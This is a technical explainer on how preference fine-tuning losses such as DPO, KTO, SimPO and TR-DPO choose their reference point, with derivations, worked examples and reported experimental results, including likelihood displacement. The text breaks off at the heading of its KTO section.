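# Reference points in preference-based fine-tuning: how DPO, KTO and related losses choose their baseline

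## What a reference point is and why a preference loss needs one

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model to people's judgements of its answers. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, and usually after further training on example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs only single answers labelled good or bad. Both methods turn an answer into a number, subtract a baseline, called the reference point, and adjust the model according to the difference. The reference point determines whether an answer counts as a gain or a loss and how much the example changes the model, so two training runs with the same data and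 formula can produce different models if their reference points differ.

### The policy, the reference policy and the implied reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) writes this product as π(y | x) and, like most of the literature, calls π the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Training changes the model's parameters θ, so the policy being trained is written π_θ.

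The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model, usually the one from which training starts. Only the trained policy's probabilities vary during optimisation (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Rafailov and colleagues used the fine-tuned model that had written the answers in the dataset as their reference. When they had no such model, they trained a substitute on the preferred answers alone.

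The implied reward of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

r_θ(x, y) = log [ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The logarithm is natural, so the implied reward is measured in nats. An implied reward of 0 means that training has not changed the answer's probability, and +1 means that the probability has grown by a factor of about 2.72. Implied rewards can reach the tens because the logarithms of the token ratios add up. If each token of a 200-token answer becomes about 10.5% more probable, the implied reward is 20 nats, and the answer has become about 485 million times more probable. The two policies are usually identical at the first step of training, so every implied reward is 0.

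The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is the average implied reward of answers drawn from the trained policy. It measures how far the trained policy has drifted, and it is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree. If the answers are drawn from the reference policy instead, the average implied reward is never positive. The sign of an average implied reward therefore depends on which policy the answers come from.

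The word "reference" has two uses that are easy to confuse. The reference policy is a model that assigns a probability to every answer, and that probability appears inside the logarithm in the implied reward. The reference point is a single number that the loss then subtracts from the implied reward. A loss can keep the reference policy and set the reference point to zero.

### The optimal policy and the term it leaves open

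The implied reward owes its name to a result about an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There one first fits a reward model r(x, y) to people's comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function. It rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, passes through one half at t = 0 and is steepest there. Equal rewards give an even chance, and an advantage of 2 gives about 88%. One then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, less a charge for drifting from the reference policy. For a given prompt the objective is

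J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where E_π is the average over answers drawn from π, and the positive constant β is the price of one nat of drift.

The appendix to Rafailov and colleagues' paper derives the best policy in a few lines. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

E_π[ log ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

The term r/β equals log exp(r/β), so it can move into the denominator of the fraction, which becomes π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That product is positive for every answer that the reference policy can produce, but over all answers it does not generally sum to one, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Let Z(x) be its sum:

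Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper policy,

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

and the quantity to minimise is now KL( π ‖ π_opt ) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π at all. The first is smallest, at zero, exactly when π equals π_opt, which is therefore the optimum. The highest attainable value of J for the prompt is β log Z(x).

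Z(x) is the partition function. Nobody can compute it directly for a real model, since the sum runs over every possible text. But one can take logarithms of the formula for π_opt and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The policy therefore determines the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

A small example shows that implied rewards don't preserve the absolute level of the true rewards. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, each with reference probability ½, with rewards 1 and 0, and β = 1. Then Z = (e + 1)/2 ≈ 1.86, the optimal probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the implied rewards are +0.38 and −0.62. Each implied reward is lower than the true reward by log Z ≈ 0.62. Adding 10 to both true rewards multiplies Z by e¹⁰, but this factor cancels in the formula for π_opt, so the probabilities and implied rewards don't change.

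Rafailov and colleagues generalize this. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they prove that equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. They also prove that, if the reference policy gives every answer some probability, each class of equivalent functions has exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref). So a policy halfway through training is also optimal for some reward, namely β times its own implied reward.

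### Two answers or one

The undetermined term β log Z(x) has no effect when people compare two answers to the same prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards, and the term cancels because it appears in both. In the toy case, the better answer wins with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73 whether or not 10 is added to both rewards. The loss needs no outside baseline because each answer is the baseline for the other.

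When a label applies to a single answer, there is no second answer to cancel out a constant added to every reward. To learn from "this answer is good", a loss therefore needs a standard for how much reward a good answer has. Ethayarajh and colleagues state this difficulty as a theorem. They define the value of an answer as σ(β(r − z₀)), where z₀ is the reference point. If z₀ is fixed, adding a constant to all the rewards changes every value but leaves the optimal policy and the preference probabilities unchanged. In the toy case with z₀ = 0, the good answer has a value of 0.73 and the mediocre one 0.50. Adding 10 to both rewards raises both values above 0.9999, and the difference between them nearly disappears.

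The argument depends on z₀ staying fixed. If z₀ is instead an average of rewards for the same prompt, it rises by 10 along with them, and the values do not change. A z₀ shared by all prompts cannot cancel shifts that differ between prompts.

The implied reward formula, β log(π/π_ref), picks one member of each class and so fixes a usable zero, but this zero is only one possible choice. At the optimum it corresponds to a true reward of β log Z(x), which is never lower than the average reward of the reference policy's answers and is usually higher. In the toy case the average is 0.50 and the zero is at 0.62, so a rare third answer worth 0.55 would be better than average but still have a negative implied reward. The people who labeled the answers may have used a different threshold.

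The same prompt-specific offset arose earlier in reinforcement learning, in a milder form. It cannot change the best policy there, but as Rafailov and colleagues point out, leaving it out can make the gradient estimates so variable that learning becomes unstable. Practitioners trained a separate value function to estimate the offset, or subtracted the reward of a human-written answer, which is a single-sample estimate of it.

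### Gains and losses in prospect theory

The name "reference point" comes from the psychology of choice. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people who decide under risk attach value to gains and losses instead of to the wealth they end up with. Their value curve normally flattens with distance from the reference point on both sides and is generally steeper for losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the curve a formula. For an outcome z and a reference point z₀,

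v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z ≥ z₀, and v(z) = −λ (z₀ − z)^α if z < z₀

They estimated the constants from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money in three one-hour sessions. The median exponent α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. With these medians, a $100 gain has a value of about 58 and a $100 loss has a value of about −129.

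The same experiment also tested whether the reference point matters. The students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning a larger prize. The median student wanted that prize to be $112 before the two gambles were equally attractive, which is $62 more to win in exchange for $30 more to lose. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to the fixed amounts, so that the first gamble paid $50 or $120 and the second paid $20 or a prize to be named. The median prize was now $149, only $29 above $120. The second gamble's worse outcome was $30 lower than the first's in both problems, but the $30 was a larger loss in the original problem and a smaller gain in the new one. They argued that a model of choice without a reference point could not account for shifts of this size.

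Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the idea to language models, with the implied reward in place of money. They admit that people almost certainly perceive the quality of text differently from monetary gambles, and they kept neither of the two constants. The exponent made optimisation numerically unstable, so they replaced the power curve with the logistic function, which also flattens on both sides of its centre. They kept mainly the structure of the psychological theory, which applies a curve to the difference between an outcome and a reference point.

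### The general form

That structure is the core of what Ethayarajh and colleagues call a human-aware loss. It assigns an answer the value

v( r_θ(x, y) − E_Q[ r_θ(x, Y′) ] )

where Q is a distribution over answers to the prompt x, Y′ is an answer drawn from Q, and the average E_Q[ r_θ(x, Y′) ] is the reference point. The curve v may never decrease, though it need not have Kahneman and Tversky's shape. The loss is an average of these values over the data, each multiplied by a nonzero coefficient, plus a constant. With the data held fixed, the curve, the coefficients and the constant must not depend on either policy; Q may depend on both.

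Choosing a reference point then means choosing Q. DPO puts all of Q's probability on the rejected answer, while KTO uses the trained policy as Q, which makes the reference point the model's average drift. The definition also allows a scaling factor on the implied reward, which is 1 in KTO and β in DPO. The code from Rafailov and colleagues therefore reports rewards already multiplied by β, so with β = 0.1 a reported reward of 2 corresponds to an unscaled reward of 20 nats.

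Ethayarajh and colleagues show that the definition also covers the clipped loss of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in this field. They define Q as a mixture of the trained and reference policies, in proportions that make the positive average under one cancel the negative average under the other, so the reference point is exactly zero. They also compared DPO and an offline variant of PPO with two methods outside the definition, on seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, the two human-aware losses did as well or better at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. The methods differ in much besides their reference points, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the reference point itself.

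### Gradient weight, saturation and batches

Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters a small step along its gradient. Since the reference policy is constant, the gradient of an answer's implied reward is simply the gradient of log π_θ(y | x), the direction that makes the answer more probable. The loss multiplies this direction by a sign and a size. The sign comes from the label: desirable answers go up and undesirable ones down. The size is the gradient weight, and here the reference point has its effect. For the value σ(β(r − z₀)), with equal coefficients of 1 on desirable and undesirable answers, it is

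β · σ(t) · (1 − σ(t)), where t = β(r − z₀)

This holds if the training code treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, as KTO's does. The weight is largest, at β/4, for an answer exactly at the reference point. With β = 0.1, it falls to 42% of that maximum at 20 nats on either side and to 7% at 40 nats. An answer is saturated when its weight is near zero, and the model learns almost nothing from it. A larger β makes answers saturate closer to the reference point. With β = 0.5, the weight falls to 7% of its maximum at 8 nats. DPO uses the logarithm of σ instead, which saturates only above the reference point. Far below that point, the weight approaches β.

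The reference point can also depend on how the training code divides a batch. Memory limits how many examples a machine can process in one forward pass, the computation that yields the probabilities. These examples form a microbatch. The code can accumulate the gradients of several microbatches before it updates the parameters, and all the examples behind one update make up the effective batch. Eight microbatches of four give an effective batch of 32, the size that Ethayarajh and colleagues used. If the loss handles each example on its own, the division hardly matters, because the gradients add up to the same total. But it does matter when the code computes the reference point from the examples in each microbatch, because an average of four numbers is noisier than an average of 32. KTO needs a microbatch of at least two to estimate the reference point in a single step.

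### Four answers

An invented example lets us compare the different reference points on the same numbers. Prompt 1 has answers A and C, and prompt 2 has answers B and D. People have labelled A and B desirable and C and D undesirable. β is 0.1. Training so far has moved all four answers in the right direction, but by very different amounts. The last two columns give the gradient weights under the logistic value for two arbitrary reference points, +10 and −10 nats.

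| Answer | Prompt | Label | Implied reward (nats) | Weight at +10 | Weight at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | desirable | +20 | 0.0197 | 0.0045 |
| B | 2 | desirable | +5 | 0.0235 | 0.0149 |
| C | 1 | undesirable | −15 | 0.0070 | 0.0235 |
| D | 2 | undesirable | −40 | 0.0007 | 0.0045 |

With the reference point at +10, B counts as a loss of 5 nats even though its probability has risen, and the two desirable answers together have more than five times the weight of the undesirable ones. If the reference point moves to −10 while the data and model stay the same, B counts as a gain of 15 nats, C has the largest weight of the four answers, and the undesirable answers together have about one and a half times the weight of the desirable ones.

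The implied rewards also do not show that A is a better answer than B. Even if the policy were optimal for people's true reward, the difference between the two true rewards would be 0.1 × (20 − 5) = 1.5 plus β(log Z(1) − log Z(2)), where Z(1) and Z(2) are the values of Z for the two prompts. B would be the better answer if log Z(2) exceeded log Z(1) by more than 15. This problem does not arise between answers to the same prompt, because they share the same Z. A is 35 nats above C, and B is 45 nats above D, regardless of the reference point.

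## DPO: the rejected answer as the reference point

DPO gets rid of the partition function by comparing only answers to the same prompt. Let y_w be the answer that people preferred and y_l the one they rejected. Under the optimal policy, the reward of each answer is β times its implied reward plus β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training in the place of the optimal one, and the difference between the two rewards becomes

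[ β r_θ(x, y_w) + β log Z(x) ] − [ β r_θ(x, y_l) + β log Z(x) ] = β [ r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ]

The two β log Z(x) terms cancel, and what is left in the brackets on the right is the pair's margin, in nats. Bradley–Terry turns β times the margin into the probability that a person prefers y_w. DPO maximises the likelihood of the recorded preferences, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

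L_DPO = −log σ( β [ r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ] )

At the first step of training every margin is normally zero, so every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Widening the margin lowers the loss. Differentiating gives the gradient for one pair, where m is the margin:

−β · σ(−βm) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

A gradient descent step pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, both with weight β σ(−βm). This weight starts at β/2, approaches β when the margin m strongly favours the rejected answer, and approaches zero when it strongly favours the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without the factor σ(−βm).

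If all the labels on a pair agree, no finite margin minimises its loss, so the margin keeps growing, but more slowly as the pair's gradient weight shrinks. If people disagree and a share p of them prefers one answer, the margin settles where the loss is lowest, at log(p/(1 − p))/β, which is 4.05 nats for p = 0.6 and β = 0.1. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a related result for a single training step: DPO raises an answer's likelihood when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance that the current model implies.

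### The rejected answer as Q

Ethayarajh and colleagues fit DPO into their general form by treating the rejected answer as part of the input. Each data point then consists of an extended prompt (x, y_l) and a single answer y_w. The policy is not conditioned on y_l, which is used only to set the reference point. Q assigns y_l a probability of one, so the reference point is r_θ(x, y_l).

Unlike KTO, DPO also differentiates through the reference point. Lowering the rejected answer's log-probability by one nat reduces the loss exactly as much as raising the preferred answer's by one nat. Training therefore moves the baseline, normally down.

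In the four-answer example, A and C form one pair and B and D the other. The margin of A–C is 20 − (−15) = 35 nats, or 3.5 after multiplication by β. Since σ(−3.5) is 0.029, the gradient weight is 0.1 × 0.029 = 0.0029. The margin of B–D is 45 nats, or 4.5 after scaling. Since σ(−4.5) is 0.011, the weight is 0.0011. Both weights started at 0.05, so these pairs now contribute little to the gradient.

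A's reference point is −15 and B's is −40. B counts as the larger gain even though its probability has grown far less than A's, because 40 of the 45 nats in its margin come from the drop in D's probability. With a shared reference point of +10, B counted as a loss. Adding 30 to all four implied rewards leaves both margins the same, so the weights don't change either.

The other pairs in the microbatch do not enter these calculations either. A's reference point is −15 whether the batch holds one pair or 128, though a larger batch makes the update direction less noisy.

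The choice of rejected answer does matter. If the dataset had paired A with a rejected answer at −2, the scaled margin would be 2.2 and the weight would be 0.010, more than three times its current value. A single answer is a noisy stand-in for what the model could have written, and increasing the batch size doesn't reduce that noise for an individual pair.

### When both answers lose probability

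If all four implied rewards fall by 30 nats, A stands at −10 and C at −45, so A is about 22,000 times less probable than under the reference policy. The DPO loss and both gradient weights do not change. The probability lost by A and C must go to other answers to the prompt, but no term in the loss determines which.

In practice, the average log-probability of the preferred answers can fall during DPO training even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

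Earlier papers had attributed the drop in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, long answers, many training examples, or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues therefore tested a setting with almost none of these factors. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models for one pass on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. They averaged the largest drop in the preferred token's probability over ten runs.

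When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and the gain went to other spellings of the same word, such as lowercase "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in all runs. Results were similar without the earlier fine-tuning, and also with IPO, a loss that replaces DPO's logistic curve with the squared distance from a target margin.

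Their explanation concerns the model's last layer. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of the hidden embedding and the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

An invented one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. "Yes" is at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction (−1) − (−2) = +1. One unit of movement adds 1 to the score of "Yes", subtracts 1 from "No" and subtracts 2 from "Never". The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 1, as the loss requires, but only the score of "Yes" rises.

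For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. To compute it, they sum the hidden embeddings along each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly, so training can hardly lower the probability of the rejected answer, the reference point, without also lowering that of the preferred answer.

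They tested the score on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by training each model separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the score's range. The higher a set's score, the more probability the preferred answers lost, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring sets they gained probability. Neither the edit distance between the answers nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted these drops.

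Their most worrying experiment used DPO solely to train models to refuse unsafe requests. They took two chat models that already refused most such requests, had each write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and labelled refusals as preferable. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. DPO instead cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on the test prompts.

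Part of the problem is that, in pairs of two refusals, one refusal served as the baseline for the other. But training only on pairs in which both answers complied also lowered the refusal rates. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusals. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

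These numbers are not necessarily typical of DPO. The models have between one and eight billion parameters, and Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless there. However, the refusal experiment follows the original DPO paper's procedure of sampling two answers from the model, labeling them, and training on them.

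Later papers treat the effect as established but propose different remedies. *ACPO* (2026) tracked the implied rewards of vision-language models. Under DPO, the reward of the preferred answers rose at first, then fell markedly after about step 1,000. An asymmetric constraint that puts most of the pressure on the rejected answer kept the preferred answers' reward steady. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers tend to go to zero, and proposes replacing the KL divergence in the underlying objective. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still uses the lost refusals as its motivating example. Another response is to use anchored losses, which also control each answer's own implied reward.

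### The reference policy as a second baseline

The margin hides another comparison, which appears if one sorts its four log-probabilities by model instead of by answer:

m = log [ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_l | x) ] − log [ π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

The first term is the trained policy's preference between the two answers. The second is the reference policy's preference, which doesn't change during training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) calls it a constant offset for each example. So DPO compares the preferred answer with the rejected one, and then compares the resulting preference with a second baseline, the reference policy's preference.

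The implied rewards in the four-answer example do not determine this second baseline. Suppose that D's log-probability under the reference policy is 60 nats higher than B's, perhaps because D is much shorter. Training has produced a margin of 45 nats in B's favour, so D is still 15 nats ahead under the trained policy, which makes it about 3.3 million times more probable than B. The gradient weight has already fallen to 0.0011, so DPO now makes very little change on this pair, even though the model still ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

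Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about which answer is better, the best DPO policy can still favour the minority's choice. If a fraction p of people prefer the majority's answer, optimal training increases the log-probability of that answer relative to the other by log(p/(1 − p))/β nats. With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, this is the 4.05 nats from above, a factor of 58. The minority's answer therefore remains more probable if the reference policy gives it more than 58 times the probability of the majority's. A smaller β makes this less likely. With β = 0.01 the gain would be 40.5 nats, and few initial preferences would be strong enough to outweigh it.

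In many projects, nobody chooses the reference policy. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports that its training software, LLaMA-Factory with the TRL library, by default freezes a copy of the policy at the start of DPO if the user doesn't name a reference model. Starting from a fine-tuned model instead of a base model then also changes the second baseline, the reference policy.

### How tightly to hold the model

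Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β and the reference policy in controlled experiments. They used DPO to train two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, a Mistral and a Tulu 2, on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They evaluated the results with AlpacaEval 2, which scores a model by the percentage of about 800 instructions on which GPT-4 prefers its answer to one written by GPT-4, corrected for length. "Ranking accuracy" in the table is the share of validation pairs in which the trained policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

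| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 7.57 | 0.435 | 8.50 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 0.495 | 9.38 | 0.462 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 0.513 | 9.96 | 0.483 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 0.544 | 10.46 | 0.536 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 0.605 | 7.86 | 0.605 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 0.704 | degenerate | 0.680 |

The best values of β are five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects had used with these models, and quality collapses just below them. A win rate of 15% on 800 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so the difference between 16.06 and 16.25 is well within sampling error. The overall improvement for Tulu 2 is modest, and much smaller than the drop at the bottom of the table.

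The ranking accuracies support the arithmetic about the second baseline. At β = 0.1, the trained Mistral model ranks answers no better than chance, although its implied rewards put the preferred answer first in 72% of the pairs. Training starts to change the reference policy's rankings to match the labels only at smaller β. But the run with the best ranking accuracy produces worse text than the run at β = 0.01, so correct ranking cannot be the only aim.

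Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse in individual tokens. As β shrinks, the probabilities of a few tokens change enormously. The token that ends an answer loses the most probability, so the outputs grow longer. A penalty on whole answers does not stop this, because a very large change to one token can be obscured by hundreds of small ones.

### Removing the reference policy, or using a stronger one

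If the reference policy gave every text the same probability, the offset in each pair would be zero. Dropping the reference policy from the DPO loss is therefore the same as using a uniform one, which Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried in KTO. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting loss corresponds to a reinforcement-learning objective that rewards randomness in the policy instead of penalizing drift from the reference policy.

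In their test on Mistral, this loss scored 12.84 and DPO scored 16.25, each at its best β. This loss also produced outputs that were on average twice as long as DPO's. Another variant, which in effect uses the probability of the answer without its prompt as the reference, scored 13.63. Both variants still improved on the untrained model, which scored 7.57.

The best β for the loss without a reference policy was 100. At that value, a margin of 0.05 nats saturates the loss on a pair, so the loss corrects wrong rankings and then has little further effect on the pair. This may be why training stays stable without a reference policy to hold the model near its starting point. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that the larger bonus for randomness prevents degeneration.

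The comparison with ORPO, a published loss that needs no reference policy and adds ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, shows how much DPO's performance depends on β. ORPO scored 14.7, higher than an earlier DPO model with β = 0.1 (13.42), but DPO with β = 0.01 scored higher than ORPO. Any claim that a new loss beats DPO is weak unless DPO's β was tuned with equal care.

Liu and colleagues then kept the DPO loss but replaced the reference policy with a more capable model. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score over all values of β they tried.

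| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The two stronger models score 20.55 and 34.40 on their own, but the higher-scoring one was the worse reference for Mistral. Tulu 2 ended below its starting score when the newer Mistral was its reference, and it degenerated at every β of 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference policy helps only if it resembles the model being trained. The two Mistrals share a base model, while Tulu 2 is derived from Llama 2.

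Four combinations give little support for a rule about resemblance between the two models, and the gain from 10.46 to 11.17 is within the noise. The gain from 16.25 to 20.25 is harder to dismiss. It brought the trained model level with its reference, and it required β = 1, a hundred times the best value when the reference was the model's own copy. When the reference is a different model, the margins no longer start at zero, so the offsets affect even the first update. In the runs with Llama 3, the two models also split text into tokens differently, but DPO still works because it uses only the probability of the whole answer.

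A later test makes elaborate choices of reference policy look less promising. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) compared several ways of combining reference models with ordinary DPO. With almost any single model as the reference, ordinary DPO did better than every combination, with one exception on UltraFeedback. The paper suggests that the reference policy mainly keeps the text coherent and regular, while the preference data supply most of the signal. That explanation fits the collapse at low β, but it fits less well with Mistral's four-point gain from a better reference. Comparing one reference with several cannot settle that disagreement.

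### Updating the reference policy during training

If the reference policy is fixed, the trained policy moves further from it at every step. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference during training. Their soft update blends the parameters of the two models after each step, with weight α on the trained policy and 1 − α on the old reference. Their hard update copies the trained policy into the reference every τ steps. They call the resulting methods TR-DPO, for "trust region".

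A hard update makes the two policies identical, so every implied reward returns to zero and every pair's weight returns to β/2 = 0.05. That is 17 times the previous weight for pair A–C and 45 times for B–D, so pairs that had almost stopped affecting training start to count again. A soft update moves the margins towards zero gradually. At α = 1 the two policies would always be identical, the weight would stay at 0.05, and the adaptive weighting that Rafailov and colleagues found necessary would disappear.

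Gorbatovski and colleagues' argument for bringing saturated pairs back starts from the falling probability of preferred answers. People usually train the reference policy on these answers, so they resemble its own output. The average implied reward of that output is never positive, so the implied rewards of preferred answers tend to fall as the model drifts from the reference. The curvature of the loss also vanishes as the margins grow, which makes it hard to reverse a run that began by lowering the probability of preferred answers. Resetting the reference policy restores the curvature. This is a hypothesis about training dynamics, not a theorem, but its prediction can be tested.

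"Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment" first tests TR-DPO on a toy problem small enough to track the probability of every possible sequence, using 100 random seeds. DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data. TR-DPO, with α = 0.6 or τ = 8, moved less probability to those sequences and raised the probability of the preferred ones.

When a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters summarized Reddit posts and GPT-4 judged the results, updating the reference improved win rates by 8.4% for DPO, 14.3% for IPO and 15% for KTO. With Llama 3 on general benchmarks, the reported gains were 9.5 points for DPO, 15.1 for IPO and 2.3 for KTO. In a sweep on a smaller Pythia model, α values around 0.5 to 0.6 worked best, and τ = 512 gave significant improvements on both datasets.

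One objection is that a moving reference policy just loosens the constraint, and the experiments of Liu and colleagues show that a smaller β does that too, without extra computation. Gorbatovski and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing models at equal KL divergence from the original model. Those trained with an updated reference scored higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. GPT-4 rated the responses, which came from one model of 2.8 billion parameters on 150 provocative prompts.

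The method has since become an option in TRL, whose code blends the models only at set intervals, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns about repeated rounds of DPO in which each round's model becomes the next round's reference. If noisy labels have trained an error into the model, that error becomes part of the baseline, and later rounds can amplify it. A fixed reference policy keeps the baseline unchanged.

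### SimPO: a length-normalised baseline and a fixed margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference policy and put two simpler devices in its place. Their loss is

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a positive constant. An answer's score is now its average log-probability per token. The rejected answer still supplies the reference point, but γ raises it, so the preferred answer must win by γ/β nats per token before it counts as a gain. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1 the required lead is half a nat per token.

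SimPO's division by length corrects for differences in answer length, as the reference policy largely does in DPO. Take a preferred answer of 300 tokens at −1.0 nats per token and a rejected one of 150 tokens at −1.2. Their total log-probabilities are −300 and −180, so the preferred answer trails by 120 nats merely because it is longer. In DPO, the reference policy also gives the longer answer a lower log-probability, so the subtraction removes most of this handicap. SimPO instead compares the averages, which put the preferred answer ahead by 0.2 nats per token. This is less than the required half a nat, so the scaled margin is still negative, at 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Meng and colleagues found that without the division, models drifted towards longer and worse answers.

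One motive for dropping the reference policy is to save memory, since training no longer has to run a second model. The other is that the finished model generates text without the reference policy. In their DPO runs, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Liu and colleagues, using whole-answer probabilities, found about the same share at β = 0.1 but 60% at β = 0.01, so part of the mismatch between the preferences and the model's probabilities comes from a β that is too large.

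In the published comparisons, SimPO did clearly better than DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral model fine-tuned on public data reached a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% with SimPO and 15.1% with DPO. For an off-the-shelf Mistral chat model, the rates were 32.1% and 26.8%. SimPO beat DPO by up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, but the methods hardly differed on MT-Bench. SimPO has no term that limits drift from the starting model, but Meng and colleagues measured a low KL divergence from it, which they credit to a small learning rate and varied data.

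SimPO has an advantage over DPO without using a reference policy, yet DPO loses quality when its reference policy is removed. *RainbowPO* (2024) lists the differences between the two losses: SimPO drops the reference policy, normalises for length and adds a margin. Liu and colleagues only removed the reference policy. Together, the results suggest that a pairwise loss can do without the reference policy if something else corrects for length and keeps training stable, and that SimPO's advantage comes more from its additions than from the removal.

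The baseline also depends on which model wrote the answers. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) measured the reference policy's preference between the two answers in UltraFeedback pairs. This offset varied less and averaged closer to zero when the model itself had written both answers than with the dataset's original answers. If the baseline is near zero for every pair, a loss can omit it with little effect. The case for keeping the reference policy is stronger when other models wrote the data.

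SimPO removes the reference policy, but this does not eliminate likelihood displacement. The analysis by Razin and colleagues treats the reference policy as a constant inside a function of the margin, and their appendix extends the analysis to SimPO. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives SimPO's gradient and objects that the fixed margin keeps pushing the model towards near-certain tokens, whether or not the answer is true, until the preferred answer leads by γ/β. The push continues beyond that point, because the gradient's sigmoid factor σ is still one half there, the value at which DPO starts.

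## KTO: the model's average drift as the reference point

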